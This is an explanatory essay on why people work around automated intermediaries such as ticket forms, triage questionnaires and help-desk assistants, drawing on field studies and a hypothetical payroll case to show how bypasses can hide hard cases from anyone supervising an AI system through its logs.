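# Workarounds to automated intermediaries and the limits of AI oversight

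## What an automated intermediary is, and what a workaround can show

An automated intermediary is software that receives, sorts, answers, routes or closes requests before a person with authority over them sees them. Examples include the web portal where an office worker reports a broken laptop and the online form that a patient in England fills in to ask for a doctor's appointment. Use of such software has grown quickly. Monthly online requests to general practices in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026), though not all the systems behind those figures use AI.

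People often go around automated intermediaries by phoning a colleague, turning up at a desk, or phrasing a request so that the software will treat it as urgent. These are workarounds, or deliberate departures from a system's prescribed use to get something done. A workaround can be evidence that the software lacks a fact that a person nearby has, or only that someone was in a hurry. The difference matters to anyone who supervises an AI intermediary by reading its records, because a case that went around the software may not be recorded anywhere.

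### The five jobs

An intermediary has to turn each request it receives into data, which a fixed form does with fields. ServiceNow's *Exploring Incident Management* (2025), the documentation for a ticketing product, lists fields for the caller, the business service, the piece of equipment and how the person made contact. An agent built on a language model accepts free text and can ask for missing information. *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of this kind that Tencent runs for users of its data platform. The assistant checks each request for required items, such as a task number and error logs, and asks the user for any that are missing.

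The software then has to classify what it receives. ServiceNow's process sets priority based on impact and urgency. Medical questionnaires often use rules under which certain answers raise a "red flag". A scoring model instead computes a number, such as a patient's risk, using patterns learned from past cases. Triage products commonly combine questions, red flags and scores. SiriusHelper's language model classifies each message as a real request or chit-chat, and politely declines the chit-chat.

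The designs differ most in how they answer. A form can show stock text, and a scoring model can rank old answers but doesn't write new ones. SiriusHelper looks for a similar ticket that staff have already solved. If it finds no match and the question is not simple, it plans a search through documents and diagnostic tools and writes a reply.

Routing by rule sends each category to a fixed destination. In *Choreographing Triage*, Brenman, Spitters and colleagues (2026) observed English general practices using a questionnaire that could redirect a patient to an emergency department before anyone at the practice had seen the request. *TeleDoCTR* (2026), a system for telecoms faults, instead predicts the destination, using a language model trained on past tickets to write the name of the responsible team. A model trained this way learns where tickets went, but not whether people phoned a particular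 engineer instead.

A request can be closed without any judgement about whether the problem was solved. ServiceNow's software can close a ticket automatically, a set time after the last update or after the recorded resolution. A chatbot often closes a request by being the last to reply. Such requests count towards the deflection rate, the share of requests that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved. Over seven days, 33.5% of the queries to SiriusHelper ended without a ticket, and Shen and colleagues count these as resolved. This count doesn't distinguish users whose problems went away from users who gave up. Ticket volume also fell by about 20.8% after allowing for growth in use. This is stronger evidence that problems were solved, but ticket volume would also fall if people had switched to phoning an engineer.

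### A ticket with no field for the decisive fact

A hypothetical case introduces the remaining terms. Dana runs payroll for a company of 400 people. One Thursday morning the payroll program will not open. The formal channel, meaning the route the company wants such requests to take, is an online ticket form with fields for the device, the program and the number of users affected. Dana enters one user. The software marks the ticket as low priority and gives a reply time of up to two working days.

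The bank stops accepting the wage file at three that afternoon, but the form has no field for the deadline. The deadline is private information, which means a fact that a person uses in a decision but the system doesn't receive. A free-text box would help, and a language model might well act on what Dana wrote there, while rules based only on the menus would not. But Dana can write down only what she knows and thinks is worth mentioning.

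So she rings Tom, who repaired the same machine last spring. Tom recognises the symptom at once, because updates tend to wipe the key that signs the wage file. He has never written this down, so it is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not recorded, and in some cases cannot. The call is an informal escalation path, an unofficial way of getting a problem to someone who can solve it. In Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary*, formal escalation means transferring the incident to a more expert team or notifying management. While Tom restores the key, Dana persuades the bank to allow another half hour and finds a colleague to check the file. This is articulation work, the unlisted work of fitting tasks, people and tools together so that the official process runs.

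If the software had passed the ticket to a person instead of deciding it, that would have been deferral. The handover is when and how the ticket and its history reach that person. If a clerk at the service desk had raised the priority and logged the change, that would have been an override, which is a recorded decision to depart from the system's recommendation.

### What counts as a workaround

In *Theory of Workarounds*, Alter (2014) deliberately defines a workaround broadly, as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working that people make to get past a perceived obstacle to their own goals or the organisation's. Someone must also be able to think of an alternative and carry it out. The definition excludes accidents, because nobody intends them, as well as formal redesign projects and sabotage by outsiders, but it can include fraud by insiders.

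Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, reviewed 84 papers, sorted the definitions into five groups, and found that researchers had not always applied the word to the same behaviour. They propose that when the designed path is blocked, a workaround offers "an alternative path to the same goal without completely removing the block". The "same goal" requirement accounts for most of what this definition excludes. For example, they discuss hospital employees who lost their jobs for looking up a congresswoman's medical records after a shooting. Alter's definition counts this as a workaround, but theirs doesn't, because no official procedure had snooping as its goal.

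The narrower definition is cleaner, but it is awkward to apply from outside. Someone who sees Dana reach for the phone cannot tell what her goal is without asking her. Starting from the wider sense lets an observer note the departure first and look into the motive afterwards. (IT departments also use the word for a temporary technical fix, which is an official product of the help desk and a different thing.)

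Workarounds also differ in what they leave on record. A bypass avoids the formal channel, so the channel holds no record of the case. Dana's call would have been a complete bypass if she had never opened the form. At one practice that Brenman and colleagues observed, an older man who spoke limited English was misunderstood at the front desk for some minutes, then repeated the name of Magdalena, a care coordinator who had translated for him before. She knew his history and arranged an immediate appointment. That practice allowed requests at the desk, so he broke no rule, but the online system would have held nothing about him.

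Other patients kept using the channel but chose words that would put their request in a particular category. They told the researchers they had learned to write "complex patient" or "severe mental illness" to get an urgent or in-person appointment. Doctors grew wary of taking such language at face value. This workaround leaves a record, but patients worded it to get the response they wanted, and a supervisor reading it cannot easily tell whether it is true.

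A person can also leave the decision in place but change how it is carried out. One man, unhappy that the system had given him a telephone appointment, complained in the waiting area. A receptionist ran upstairs, and the doctor who was due to phone him that afternoon saw him in person instead. Staff may also make a patient wait longer. A triage doctor gave a patient who made requests twice a week a later slot than the next one free, hoping she would learn to manage more by herself. An appointment list usually shows the slot but not the reasoning behind it.

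### Five causes, and which of them matter

Dana's phone call looks the same from outside whatever prompted it.

| Cause | Why Dana rings Tom | What would make the call unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the system cannot receive | The form has no place for the bank's deadline | A way to enter the deadline |
| A category it lacks | The menu offers "hardware" and "software", and a lost signing key fits neither | A new category with a team behind it |
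| An authority it lacks | The software identifies the fault but has no permission to reissue a key | Permission, or a route to someone who has it |
| Delay or effort | The form would work, but it has twenty fields and Tom picks up at once | A shorter form or a faster queue |
| Private advantage | Dana wants to jump a queue that has ranked her correctly | Nothing the company would wish to build |

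People may work around an automated intermediary because it lacks a fact, category or authority they need, which is a limit on what the software can take into account or do. They may also want to avoid the delay that comes with using it. If they work around it for private advantage, the software may be working as intended.

Real cases of each are easy to find. In *ASTRA*, Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues (2026) tested a team of language-model agents on 987 telecoms fault tickets. The agents named the right family of components, or something more exact, in 59.9% of their reports, and did much worse on hardware faults than on software or configuration faults (a standardised difference of 0.80, large by the usual convention). The researchers attribute this difference to the agents receiving evidence only as text. That is plausible, but hardware faults may be harder for engineers too, and the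 gap alone cannot show whether the explanation is right. For a missing category, Alter cites purchasing software that could not issue an order for zero dollars, so staff entered five dollars whenever a vendor gave something away. For missing authority, patients in the study by Brenman and colleagues could not reply to a triage decision through the online channel unless the doctor enabled replies. This restriction is a safety measure to stop messages from sitting unread, but it also means that the channel cannot reopen its own decision.

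The remaining causes produce equally inventive behaviour. Alter describes hospital and factory staff who log on once and let colleagues share the session, because logging on repeatedly is a nuisance. He also reports a study of stroke diagnoses in two New England states. It found that the share doctors coded as the more severe and better-paid type rose from 28% to 72% after payment began to depend on the diagnosis. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), on warehouse workers, notes that researchers call this use of loopholes for one's own benefit "gaming the system".

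Some workarounds show that the software correctly detected a problem. In nursing homes that Alter discusses, the ordering system blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff entered several smaller doses to reach the full amount instead of raising the order with the pharmacist or physician. Anyone who took every workaround as a sign of missing knowledge would wrongly conclude that the block should be removed.

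The cause of a workaround does not determine whether it is harmful. Marjolein van Offenbeek's *Digital workarounds* (University of Groningen, 2026) reports on 116 professionals and managers in two hospitals. The harmful workarounds were those that departed from both the software's design and the organisation's purpose, as when a physician unsure of a billing code enters a random one and never corrects it. That workaround is harmful even though the physician lacked a fact.

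The cause of a workaround is seldom clear from the behaviour alone. One study of hospital barcode systems, also in Alter's review, found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including chewed wristbands, failing batteries and emergencies. Causes also combine. The two-day delay hurts Dana only because of a deadline that the form has no field for. Readers of any study of workarounds therefore have to ask which cause the researchers found and how they know. The most convincing evidence would come from changing one thing, for example by adding the missing field, and seeing whether the phone calls stop.

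### Two senses of AI oversight

"AI oversight" can mean an AI system watching a flow of requests and picking out those that need attention, or people supervising that system, largely through its records. A bypass damages both kinds of oversight, in different ways. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the human kind in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene.

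An AI system that monitors a flow of cases never receives those that bypass it, so it cannot classify them or defer them to anyone. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand unusual cases to people, since even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if it has no way to escalate. Learning to defer, which trains a system to choose which cases to pass on, addresses that fault only for cases the system receives. Workarounds also remove a chance to improve the system. SiriusHelper's maintenance software analyzes the tickets that users escalate, looks for the reason the assistant failed, and turns some of the solutions into new procedures, but a user who calls an engineer directly leaves no ticket to analyze.

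The tools human supervisors use to monitor automated systems record overrides but miss bypasses. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends recording and analysing every override, tracking how often overrides occur, and auditing a sample of decision logs, such as 10%. Auditing every log would still not reveal Dana's call. A falling override rate could even mean that staff have stopped using the software. The checklist also includes appeal routes and feedback from the people affected, so supervisors could learn of a bypass that way, but only if someone who already has what they need reports it.

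Logs can reveal some workarounds. van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the SWORD to the Test*, searched the event records of two hospital departments and identified 11 types of workaround with little prior knowledge of how the departments worked. But the method can only find workarounds that leave a trace in the records, such as a step out of order. Bartelheimer, Löhr and colleagues (2025), in *Workarounds as a Cause of Mismatches in Business Processes*, point out that this kind of analysis assumes that the records match the work, which they do not always do.

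### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory, including the study of street-level bureaucracy (the discretion of front-line officials), can explain why a formal channel leaves things out and why the cases missing from it are unlikely to be a random sample. It cannot establish how often this happens in a given office. Field studies are the best source on causes because researchers watch workers and ask why they act as they do. These studies provide weaker evidence about whether the workers were right.

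Outcome data are better for that, because they let researchers compare what happened after an override with what the system had recommended. They cover only recorded departures, so they are at most indirect evidence about bypasses. In experiments with AI agents, researchers can withhold a fact and check whether the agent hands the case over, though the setting is artificial. Research on informal help and tacit knowledge is relevant to what an organisation loses when people stop ringing Tom. Case reports can establish that a particular failure happened, and laws on reaching a human set out what people may demand, but neither shows how often these things happen.

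## Theory: why a formal channel leaves things out

### Why front-line staff keep their discretion

Managers tried to run public services by written rules long before offices had ticketing software, and front-line staff departed from those rules. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the best-known account of why. It covers police officers, teachers, judges, welfare workers and others who deal with the public in person and have wide discretion over what each person receives. Lipsky argued that their daily decisions add up to the agency's real policy, even when they depart from the written one.

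Better rules would not remove this discretion, partly because some situations are too complicated for instructions to cover, such as a police officer's encounter with a hostile stranger. In others, the public wants a response to the particular person, as when a judge weighs the circumstances of an offence. Lipsky adds that discretion also persists because it raises workers' opinion of themselves and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being, which helps both groups accept the system. Extra rules may not even reduce discretion. Welfare regulations had become so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic of them consistently.

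Supervision is difficult when an agency wants its staff to respond freshly to each case, because it cannot specify the right response in advance and so has nothing to check the actual response against. Agencies instead measure what they can count, and staff adjust their work to those measures. Police in Washington, D.C. took pride in a fall in serious crime until a study found that officers were valuing most burglaries at under fifty dollars, the threshold for counting them as serious crimes. Written records are also a weak check, because the workers under review write them, often with little detail and with later criticism in mind. A file can show that a social worker asked the required questions, but it can seldom show that they were the right questions for that family.

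Lipsky's most useful example of a workaround comes from US government hospitals for military veterans. The rules barred these hospitals from treating outpatients, except under a category called "Pre-Bedcare", for people who needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Doctors put many patients in this category, but the hospitals admitted very few of them. Lipsky infers that the doctors were using it to give the outpatient care they thought right. Then the hospitals began to allow outpatient treatment. At one of them, the new programme took in 148 patients in its first five months, while Pre-Bedcare fell from 122 patients to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from Pre-Bedcare to the new programme. This is good evidence that doctors had used the workaround partly because there was no outpatient category. Until then, the hospital's records had described many patients as awaiting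 admission when their doctors probably didn't expect to admit them.

Lipsky concluded that such services need human judgment "that cannot be programmed and for which machines cannot substitute", but he did not think the judgment was always good. Some staff showed favouritism and relied on stereotypes. At one employment agency, counsellors neglected people who were hard to place after managers began scoring the counsellors on placements. A clerk's departure from a rule is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the clerk knew better.

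### What an algorithm does with a new case

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, apply Lipsky's account to software that makes decisions about people directly. Their main claim is that a person who meets an unfamiliar case can rethink what the rule is for before deciding, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training. Its developers can correct that boundary only after a decision, usually because someone has complained, and by then the software may have decided hundreds of thousands of similar cases.

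Facebook's rule on nudity illustrates the difference. Mothers protested in 2008 when the company acted against photographs of them breastfeeding, and it made an exception. Its moderators soon had to decide whether the exception covered a baby who was not actually feeding, or an older child. They debated the exception's purpose and developed an interpretation as cases arose. An image classifier trained on earlier decisions would sort the same photographs without that debate.

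YouTube's software for deciding which videos could earn advertising money rejected some with "transgender" in the title. When the creators removed the word and changed nothing else, the software allowed advertising again. As such errors mounted, creators began to bypass the system by asking viewers to support them through Patreon, an outside payment service.

Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would fix these errors. Culture changes, so old examples mislead. Some combinations of circumstances are also so rare that a data set a hundred times larger might contain only one more defendant like the one in court. They add that societies insist on trials largely because a relevant fact may be one that nobody foresaw or that no form can record. A missing fact is a different problem from a badly drawn boundary, and the difference matters more as the software improves.

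Their theory deals mainly with decisions that software makes alone, but people usually remain somewhere in the process. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) therefore draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly where rules governed almost everything. The machines still broke down unpredictably, and only the maintenance workers could repair them. They kept up an appearance of following the rules while deciding for themselves how and when to do repairs, which gave them considerable power in the factory. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that rigid rules move discretion to wherever events remain uncertain, and that automation does the same.

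One of their examples is a system in Los Angeles that automatically ranked homeless people for housing using answers to a survey. But staff at different agencies had their own ideas about how to record the answers, and judged the same applicants differently. Anyone auditing the ranking would have found a consistent calculation, because staff used their discretion earlier, when entering the data. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, software often decides whether workers have done a small paid task properly, and workers privately share advice about which clients reject good work.

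Pääkkönen and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the argument, so the cases cannot establish how common the pattern is. They do suggest that a supervisor should pay attention to whoever fills in the form, keeps the software running, or knows how to get a rejected request through. Crozier's factory also suggests that Tom, who fixed Dana's payroll program from memory, may have a selfish reason not to write the fix down, since people need him as long as only he knows it.

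### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tom could write down the fix in a minute if somebody asked him. Some knowledge is harder to write down, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, explains the mechanism Polanyi proposed. A person relies on many half-noticed clues to grasp a whole, as when recognising someone in a portrait. If they inspect the clues one at a time, they lose sight of the whole. The inspection also relies on further unnoticed clues, so any written list of them is incomplete.

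The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stands in the way of stating it.

**Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but instead pass on by working together, as an expert does with an apprentice. Tom's knowledge that updates wipe the signing key is relational. If someone wrote it down, a language model could learn it from one sentence.

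**Somatic** tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Nobody learns to ride from a manual, though Collins accepts that a machine could have such skills in principle. Text may carry more of this knowledge than expected. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that a person immersed for long enough in a specialist group's talk can pass for a member in conversation. A model might therefore learn to discuss a grinding disk drive much as an engineer would, although it could not hear the drive without a microphone.

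**Collective** tacit knowledge is a grasp of how a social group does things, including when its members may break a rule. People acquire it by taking part in the group. Collins held that machines could not acquire it, and gave driving in traffic as an example. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also predicted that computers would never drive, arguing that driving depends on skills nobody can spell out as instructions. Lowney points out that cars now drive themselves in traffic, but still thinks both men had identified something real. He compares tacit knowing with neural networks, which combine many inputs into a result that nobody can fully break down into rules. If that comparison is right, software can acquire a skill without anyone first putting it into words, and an old argument against machines is much weaker.

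Collins has changed his criticism accordingly. Older AI programs contained rules that programmers had extracted from experts, whereas language models learn from human language itself, which he considers much closer to the way people learn from a society. His main objection now is that learning from the internet is not the same as being brought up in a society. Children first learn to speak, and to tell true from false, within a family, and language models have had no such upbringing. He also points out that the internet does not contain all human knowledge.

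Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that much of what formal channels leave out is conversation. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it "professionally done", yet they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style seemed wrong to them. Collins and Thorne argue that experts form such judgments largely through conversation in closed groups, which language models do not have access to.

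Some of the physicists' reasons are less tacit than this suggests. A model with a search tool could look up the author's record or detect that the journal and its authors mostly cite one another. It would have more trouble detecting that nobody in the field mentions the journal.

In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, but about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new written discussion of the puzzle or to manual corrections, and deny that the models had become better at reasoning. Their explanation is plausible for a famous puzzle but cannot explain correct answers to questions that nobody has discussed.

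Their argument is stronger in an ordinary office. Later models can learn from the puzzles that defeat a chatbot because people publish them, but nobody publishes the fact that updates wipe a key at Dana's company, or that doctors at some English practices have grown wary of the words "complex patient".

### Limits of reasoning and limits of the channel

The main objection to these theories is that they were developed for rigid systems. Lipsky was thinking of manuals and regulations, Crozier of a factory rulebook, and Alkhatib and Bernstein of algorithms with boundaries fixed in advance. A current language model can do much of what Alkhatib and Bernstein thought only a person could do. It can read Dana's ticket in her own words, detect that it doesn't fit the menu, take into account what the priority rule is for, and recommend an exception before anyone has corrected it.

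They allowed for this possibility. They stated their assumptions that algorithms need feedback or further training to update what they have learned, and that algorithms will keep being confidently wrong about unusual cases. They wrote that the situation might improve if either assumption changed.

The assumption about retraining no longer holds for a single case, because a model can reconsider a rule while working on a request, although it may need a stored note to treat the next similar request the same way. The assumption about confidence is harder to dismiss. A capable model can recognise an odd request from its contents, but if the decisive fact is missing, the request may look ordinary and the model has no particular reason to doubt its answer.

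*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the process of control into sensing, decision-making and intervention, each of which can fail separately. Sensing can fail because the information is distorted, too coarse or too late. Decision-making can fail because it is too rigid, and intervention can fail because it happens at the wrong time or in the wrong place. In these terms, a limit of reasoning is a failure of decision-making, which a better model can fix, while a limit of the channel is a failure of sensing or intervention. However well a model reasons, it cannot use a deadline that nobody gave it or reissue a key without permission.

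By this test, several well-known failures look like limits of reasoning. A model that understood the videos on YouTube could tell a discussion of gender identity from sexual content. A better model could also improve crowd-work software that rejects good answers because they are unusual, at least where the answer can be judged from its text. In the Los Angeles survey, by contrast, a better ranking model cannot recover what a person said if two agencies record that person's answer differently.

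The division is not strict, because a model can ask questions. Tencent's assistant already does so when an error log is missing. A stronger model might infer that payroll faults often come with deadlines and ask Dana about hers. Her reply would add the deadline to the record. Asking works only if someone is available, knows the answer and is willing to give it. Dana would not know to mention the signing key, because only Tom knows that it matters.

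Wider access to data would shrink the channel limits further, probably by a lot. The bank's deadline is very likely in a contract or an old email, and Tom may have explained the key to somebody in a chat message. Collins and Thorne treat emails and texts between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation, so an agent that could read them would have access to some of the talk that models otherwise miss. Transcripts of phone calls would add more. Collins suggested in 2024 that language models might come to understand speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire something like a child's early socialisation.

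Some gaps would remain even with wider access. People don't usually write down the smell of an overheating power supply, and they keep some facts out of the record on purpose. The workers Lipsky described wrote defensively because they expected others to scrutinise the file, and employees who know that software reads their messages may have their frank conversations elsewhere. There are also good reasons to refuse access. The Los Angeles database held entries about drug abuse and sexual behaviour, and according to Pääkkönen and colleagues, the researcher Virginia Eubanks argued that the system amounted to a tool for surveying and sanctioning the homeless.

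More data would not give an agent more authority either. Dana's employer could let the agent reissue signing keys, and a record of good decisions would make that easier to justify, but someone at the company would still have to accept the risk of a wrongly signed wage file. None of these theories predicts how limited the channel would remain in a given office.

### How bypasses make hard cases look rare

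Even a modest limit on what a channel can record can distort the records that supervisors rely on. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests a month, and 100 of them depend on a fact that the channel cannot record. Sixty of the people with these hard cases know someone like Tom and ring him without opening a ticket. The other 40 use the software, as do the 900 people with ordinary requests. The log then holds 940 requests, and about 4.3% of them are hard, compared with 10% of all the requests people made.

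A supervisor could not find even those 40 by reading the log, because the log doesn't include the fact that makes them hard. Some would surface later as reopened tickets or complaints. So an unusually thorough audit would find 4.3%.

In general, if *h* is the true share of hard cases and *b* is the fraction of them that bypass the channel, the share in the log is *h*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *hb*), provided that every ordinary request stays in. With 100 hard cases in 1,000, it falls as follows:

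| Hard cases that bypass the channel | Hard cases in the log | All requests in the log | Hard share in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 30 | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 40 | 940 | 4.3% |
| 90 | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |

The better the informal route works, the easier the workload looks to anyone reading the log.

Suppose the company tests an AI agent on the logged requests and knows the right answers. For simplicity, assume the agent gets every ordinary request right and every hard one wrong. It scores 900 out of 940, or 95.7%. The managers then decide that phone calls are wasting the engineers' time and remove the engineers' numbers from the directory, so all 1,000 requests go to the agent. Its accuracy drops to 90%, and its errors rise from 40 a month to 100, although the agent has not changed. The 60 new errors are all on problems that people used to take to the engineers.

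A tester who knew the true share of hard cases could correct the score in advance by giving those cases more weight, but only if the 40 in the log resemble the 60 outside it. The two groups may differ. The people who rang had a contact and knew that the problem needed an engineer, while those who used the form may have been newer or had less urgent problems. Statistical tests for private information in recorded overrides have the same limitation, because they can use only the cases that the system received.

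The example also depends on hard cases leaving the channel more often than ordinary ones. If the form were so slow that 60% of people with either kind of request rang an engineer, the log would hold 360 ordinary requests and 40 hard ones, and the hard share would be the correct 10%. If people with ordinary requests were more likely to ring, perhaps out of impatience, hard cases would look too common in the log. Lipsky's and Crozier's accounts both give some reason to expect hard cases to leave more often, since discretion matters most in cases the rules don't cover. But delay and queue-jumping could produce either of the other patterns. To learn which is happening, a company would need to find out from the engineers how many calls they got and what the calls were about, before it removed their numbers.

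## Field studies of ticketing, help desks and workflow software

Researchers have to watch the work or talk to the people who do it to learn what a log leaves out. They have done so in print rooms, call centres, IT departments, hospitals and supermarkets. Most of the software they studied followed fixed rules. A language model would remove some of the obstacles they describe, but people would still decide what to tell it and what to write down afterwards.

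### Records kept for a client

Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995), in *Workflow From Within and Without*, studied a British printing company that had taken over a government department's print rooms. They did fieldwork at two sites in the north of England and one in London. The contract required the company to track its work with software, which the researchers call PF2, that captured data on the shop floor in real time. The two sides met every month to inspect the reports.

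PF2 required office staff to register each job before anyone began it. A print operator then used a keypad to log the start of each process, such as copying or binding, and logged the materials used and wasted at the end. The software allowed only one operator per process, and an operator could have only one process running at a time.

Print workers started urgent jobs before the order form arrived, and printed the covers of a monthly report before they had its contents. An operator would set a machine to run thousands of copies and scan the next few jobs in the meantime. Colleagues shared any job that turned out to be bigger than expected, and at one northern site they could pass work to Mary at the service counter with a glance through a window. These habits kept people and machines evenly busy, but PF2 couldn't accommodate most of them. Nobody could log a job that had no number yet. When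 three people worked on one job, they had to agree which of them would appear to have done it, and the other two might appear idle.

The London printers coped by using two features of PF2. One let them log several small jobs together, but it divided the totals equally, so a job of two copies and a job of two hundred appeared to use the same amount of paper. The other let them enter a second process after they had finished it. They worked overtime every week, and in six months they cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days.

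The northern printers did not use the keypads. They wrote notes on the paper docket that travelled with each job, and one office worker typed everything into PF2 at the end of the day or the next morning. This gave the department an account of what it was paying for, which was the contract's main purpose. But because the entries were typed in later, an auditor would have been wrong to treat them as live measurements, and nobody could use them to see what was currently happening on the shop floor.

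Bowers and colleagues accept that an organisation can have good reasons for wanting a detailed account of work it pays for. They think a system like PF2 might be reasonable if bidders included the extra labour in their price, and they do not conclude that the department should have dropped it.

Staff have a stronger motive to shape the record when a client can fine their employer. De Paula, Cavalcante and Pinhanez (2012), in *Service Infrastructures*, examined ten months of tickets from four teams at a large company that ran other firms' computer systems. The client's contract set a time limit for each type of ticket, and the company could face penalties for missing too many limits. The researchers plotted how much of the limit each ticket had used, then showed the system administrators the charts and asked about the odd patterns.

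The team that handled backups closed many tickets right at the time limit. Restoring a backup could take longer than the contract allowed, so the team had informally agreed to "stop the clock" while a restore was running. Administrators also contested late tickets that had first gone to the wrong team, which happened partly because help-desk staff tended to send faults they didn't understand to the operating-system teams. If waiting for information had made a ticket late, an administrator might ask to have it removed from the database so that it wouldn't count against the team.

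Stopping the clock was sometimes defensible, because a time limit that the client's own slow equipment makes impossible to meet is a poor measure of the administrators' work. But it also protected the team from blame, and nobody could tell the two motives apart by reading the tickets. In either case, the recorded time no longer matched how long the client had waited.

The targets also gave teams a reason to keep easy tickets. Monitoring scripts generated many false alarms, which staff could close quickly. A team that receives 950 such alarms and 50 hard faults in a month, and is late with 25 of the hard ones, meets its target on 97.5% of tickets. If someone fixes the scripts so that 900 alarms disappear, the team is still late with 25, but its score falls to 75%. Easy tickets can therefore make hard cases look rare even when the log includes all of them.

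### How help desks find answers

Help-desk records can contain little detail even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Ackerman and Halverson (1998), in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, report on 18 months of fieldwork at a Silicon Valley company's telephone hotline, which answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel rules. They analysed one call almost line by line. It concerned an employee they call Michelle, who could not get discounted glasses because the eye-care provider had no record that she was covered.

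The agent, Joan, opened a record in the call-tracking software, checked Michelle's details in the staff phone list and wrote her social security number on scrap paper. She carried the paper to a shared terminal behind her cubicle and looked Michelle up in the benefits database, which listed her as covered. Joan had no routine for handling conflicting records in two companies' databases, so she asked Nichole, a senior agent. Nichole told her to find out what the provider needed and then escalate the case to the benefits department. While explaining this to Michelle, Joan vaguely remembered an earlier case in which the provider had accepted the hotline's word. She called the provider and persuaded its agent to accept it again.

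Ackerman and Halverson count nine "memory states" in this procedure, meaning points at which a person, a device or a piece of paper held some of the information. They include the telephone system, the tracking record, the scrap paper, the benefits database and Joan's short-term memory. Joan got the idea that solved the problem by remembering the earlier case, without looking it up. Because she did not escalate, the benefits department had no case to learn from.

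Hotline agents were also careful about escalating because they felt that the benefits staff looked down on them, and unnecessary referrals made the tension worse. A supervisor who saw few escalations might conclude that few calls were difficult, when agents were partly avoiding an awkward conversation.

Agents also decided how much to write based on who was likely to read it. *Reexamining Organizational Memory*, which draws on the same fieldwork, describes a simpler call to verify someone's employment at the company. Joan entered few details because she knew from experience that nobody was likely to consult the record again. This was sensible for the hotline but would be unhelpful to anyone who later wanted to train software on the records.

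Ackerman and Halverson explain that Joan did not search the hotline's documents because agents had to start forming an answer within 45 to 60 seconds, too little time to read dozens of search results. A language model could now read them in that time, so this part of the analysis is dated. The model still could not use the earlier case unless somebody had written it down.

For *Talking About Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr followed technicians who repaired photocopiers for Xerox, and he described how they passed on much of their knowledge through stories. The company gave them manuals with step-by-step diagnostic procedures, but the manuals could not anticipate every fault. Technicians handled the rest partly by telling one another about difficult machines, over meals or beside a broken copier. A service record that names the replaced part does not normally include the story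 that led the technician to it.

Organisations do try to write such knowledge down. Halverson, Erickson and Ackerman (2004), in *Behind the Help Desk*, followed one such attempt at a large organisation for two years. It began as a database of common problems for the help desk's own staff and ended as a set of frequently asked questions on the intranet for the people who called the help desk. Changes in management, incentives and software affected how it developed. A knowledge base is therefore a poor guide to what staff know, as its contents also depend on who had a reason to write them and for whom.

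Informal help can leave a fuller record than official help. In *The Zephyr Help Instance*, Ackerman and Palen (1996) studied a chat channel at MIT where anyone could ask or answer questions. A few students had started it in 1988, and no authority managed it. The only procedure was a custom of checking the online manuals before asking, which regular users enforced fairly gently. They analysed a log of 30,052 messages from the autumn of 1993 and conducted 19 interviews. Of the 540 users, about 8% were regulars, and 39% sent four messages or fewer.

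Answers often came within a minute, and strangers corrected one another. When someone asked what the three numbers in a computer's "load average" meant, the first reply was a guess, the second was only "1 5 15", and a third person explained that they were averages over the last one, five and fifteen minutes. In 1993 the university could have read the log to find out what its manuals failed to explain. People now take many such questions to chatbots.

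Even this log was incomplete. Ackerman and Palen had evidence from interviews and observation that private messages between two people were more common than messages to public channels. Users also ignored older messages, so a question not answered within a few minutes probably never would be. A reader of the log cannot tell whether the asker then gave up or went to find a friend.

### Attempts to count

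In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied American hospitals where nurses had to scan a barcode on each drug and another on the patient's wristband, so that software could check both against the medication order. Between 2003 and 2006 they watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings, examined a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and read the software's logs.

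They sorted the 15 types of workaround, which Alter's review also mentions, into three groups. Nurses skipped steps, such as scanning a sleeping patient's wristband. They did steps out of order, for example by recording a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. They also added steps. Some attached copies of patients' barcodes to a doorframe, a cart or a belt ring and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Many of the causes were physical, including torn labels, unreliable wireless connections and computer carts too big for the patient's room. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review of interview and observation studies, also found problems with the supply of working barcodes and with inflexible software.

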